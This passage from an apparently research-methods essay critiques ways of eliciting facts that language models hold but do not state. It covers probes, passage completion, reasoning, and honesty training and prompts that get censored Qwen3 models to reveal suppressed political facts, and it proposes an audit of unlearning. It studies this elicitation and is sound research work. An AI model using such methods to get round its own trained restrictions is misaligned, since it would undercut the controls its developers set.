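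How surprising this is depends on the number of wrong candidates, $n$. A scorer that ranked answers at random would put the correct one first in one case out of $n + 1$, which is 14% of the time with six wrong candidates and 1% with a hundred. The Volvo question has only four, though questions about authors and spouses presumably have many more. It would also help to see how the probe scores false answers that the model never generated, such as someone else's spouse. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the added answer stands out for some reason other than being true.

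Like a searched prompt, the probe might supply the answer itself, because it learns from labeled answers to about 2,000 other questions. The researchers kept the test facts out of training, but those facts may still share patterns with the training questions. They chose relations they considered hard to guess, yet on LAMA a simple word-counting classifier predicted 62% of the manufacturers from the products' names. The Volvo example has the same weakness, since a rule such as "prefer answers that share a word with the question" would also rank all eight pairs correctly. That rule would help less with spouses, but the gap appeared there too.

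A natural control would train the same kind of probe, for the same questions and answers, on the activations of a randomly initialized network.

### Completing the original passage

Calderon and colleagues test whether a fact is stored by showing the model the source passage up to the answer, about 116 words on average. In one version, the model continues the text, and in another, it answers a question placed at the end. The model passes a version if more than half of its gradable replies are correct.

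A language model selected the facts that a reader shouldn't be able to guess from the passage, and the results include a rough check on its choices. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed the storage test on at least 85% of the facts, so the passages don't give most answers away to a weak model. But a stronger model might guess many more answers from the same clues. Testing it on passages written after its training ended would show how many.

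The scoring rules also affect the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has an independent 92% chance of passing each test on every fact. Then $1 - 0.08^2 = 99.4\%$ of the facts would count as stored, but only $0.92^4 = 72\%$ as known. These figures are close to the published ones for the strongest models, even though every fact in this example is equally easy to recall.

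Real failures are spread less evenly than that. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even when the questions ran in the same direction as the source text. Recall does seem to be a problem, though the contrast between "one of two" and "all four" makes it look larger than it is.

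Step-by-step reasoning helped, even though these questions don't require a chain of deductions. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The second figure is a control that estimates how often reasoning reaches an answer by inference or luck. It may be somewhat too low an estimate for the stored facts, because they are probably about better-documented subjects, where guessing is also easier.

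*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) attributes the benefit to two mechanisms. The extra tokens give the model more room for computation, and the model can write down related facts that then lead it to the right answer. In the second case, the model produces its own cue, so nobody else can have put the answer in it.

### Training on something else

The procedure can also leave out the subject being tested. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied open models whose developers had trained them to avoid certain political topics or make false statements about them. The models sometimes answered correctly anyway, which suggested that they held the facts.

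The researchers wrote 90 test questions, collected more than 1,500 reference facts from an uncensored model, and had a different model check them. They then tried general ways of making two Qwen3 models more forthcoming, including examples of truthful answers on other subjects and further training on data that rewards honesty. Across ten replies per question combined, the smaller model covered 26% of the facts before any intervention and 73% after the honesty training.

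They argue that the methods "cannot teach the models any of the hidden facts", because none of the methods uses data on those topics. Premise 3 of the lower-bound argument holds here because the training data leaves those topics out.

This is a strong argument against direct teaching. The sensitive topics entered only through ten development questions, which the researchers used to choose the best version of each method. Choosing one of 16 versions, for example, conveys at most four bits of information, far too little to encode hundreds of facts. They also considered whether the models might have picked up information from training examples written by Western models. When they regenerated the examples with the censored models themselves, the results were generally better.

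Another comparison bears on how the methods work. Training on a generic set of instructions, with no emphasis on honesty, also made the replies more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. This suggests that the methods partly work by disrupting the habit of withholding, which fits the idea that the facts were there all along. (Training on the same generic questions with answers from DeepSeek, another censored model, made the replies less truthful. So it isn't true that any extra training helps.)

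The argument does less to rule out guessing. A model could guess that people lit candles to remember the dead, and so appear to recall a fact about an event it knew little about. Some methods also produced much longer replies, and a longer reply mentions more facts, right and wrong. The researchers partly allow for this by counting a fact only if the ten replies state it correctly more often than they contradict it.

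A prompt can also give away the direction of the answer without containing any facts. One of the most effective methods used a prompt stating that a biased answer had come first and an objective one would follow. A model could respond by reversing the official account, which would be right on some questions. The honesty training is less open to this objection because it doesn't mention the topics.

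Running the same training on a model that never learned the facts would measure how much guessing contributes. Such a model is hard to find for famous events, but one could ask about invented events instead and count the details the model confidently supplies. The two most effective prompting methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though no method eliminated false replies.

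### Crossed starts as an audit of unlearning

Unlearning audits with soft prompts failed because optimizing the prompt could make a model produce the deleted text even if it had never been trained on it. Crossed starts might work better because they measure the model's preference between answers without forcing it to produce one. An auditor could take questions about TOFU's fictional authors, begin each reply with the first token of either the correct answer or another author's answer, and record which start the model continues more confidently.

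A model that never trained on TOFU should favor the right start about half the time, or somewhat more often if names and question wording give hints. If the unlearned model does no better, this test has found no trace of the facts. If it does clearly better, some trace of them has survived. Distinguishing a 60% preference from a 50% one with 80% reliability would take roughly 390 questions per model.

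The table compares the designs. Controls marked "would need" in the last column are suggestions based on the objections above.

| Design | What goes in | What could leak | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token cue (Sok and colleagues) | First token of the answer | Enough of a hint to guess the rest | Crossed starts of the same answer type and similar probability |
| Crossed starts (Sok and colleagues) | One right and one wrong first token | Clues in the subject's name | Would need partner questions about similar subjects |
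| Probe (*Inside-Out*) | The correct answer, unmarked, and about 2,000 labeled questions | Patterns shared by the training and test questions | Would need the same probe on a network without the facts |
| Passage completion (Calderon and colleagues) | Source text up to the answer | Clues in the passage | A filter for guessable facts; would also need passages newer than the model |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Calderon and colleagues) | The question only | Inference and lucky guesses | Recovery rate on facts that fail the storage test |
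| Unrelated training data (Casademunt and colleagues) | Honesty data on other topics and ten development questions | Guesses that longer, franker replies happen to get right | Counting contradictions; would also need questions about invented events |
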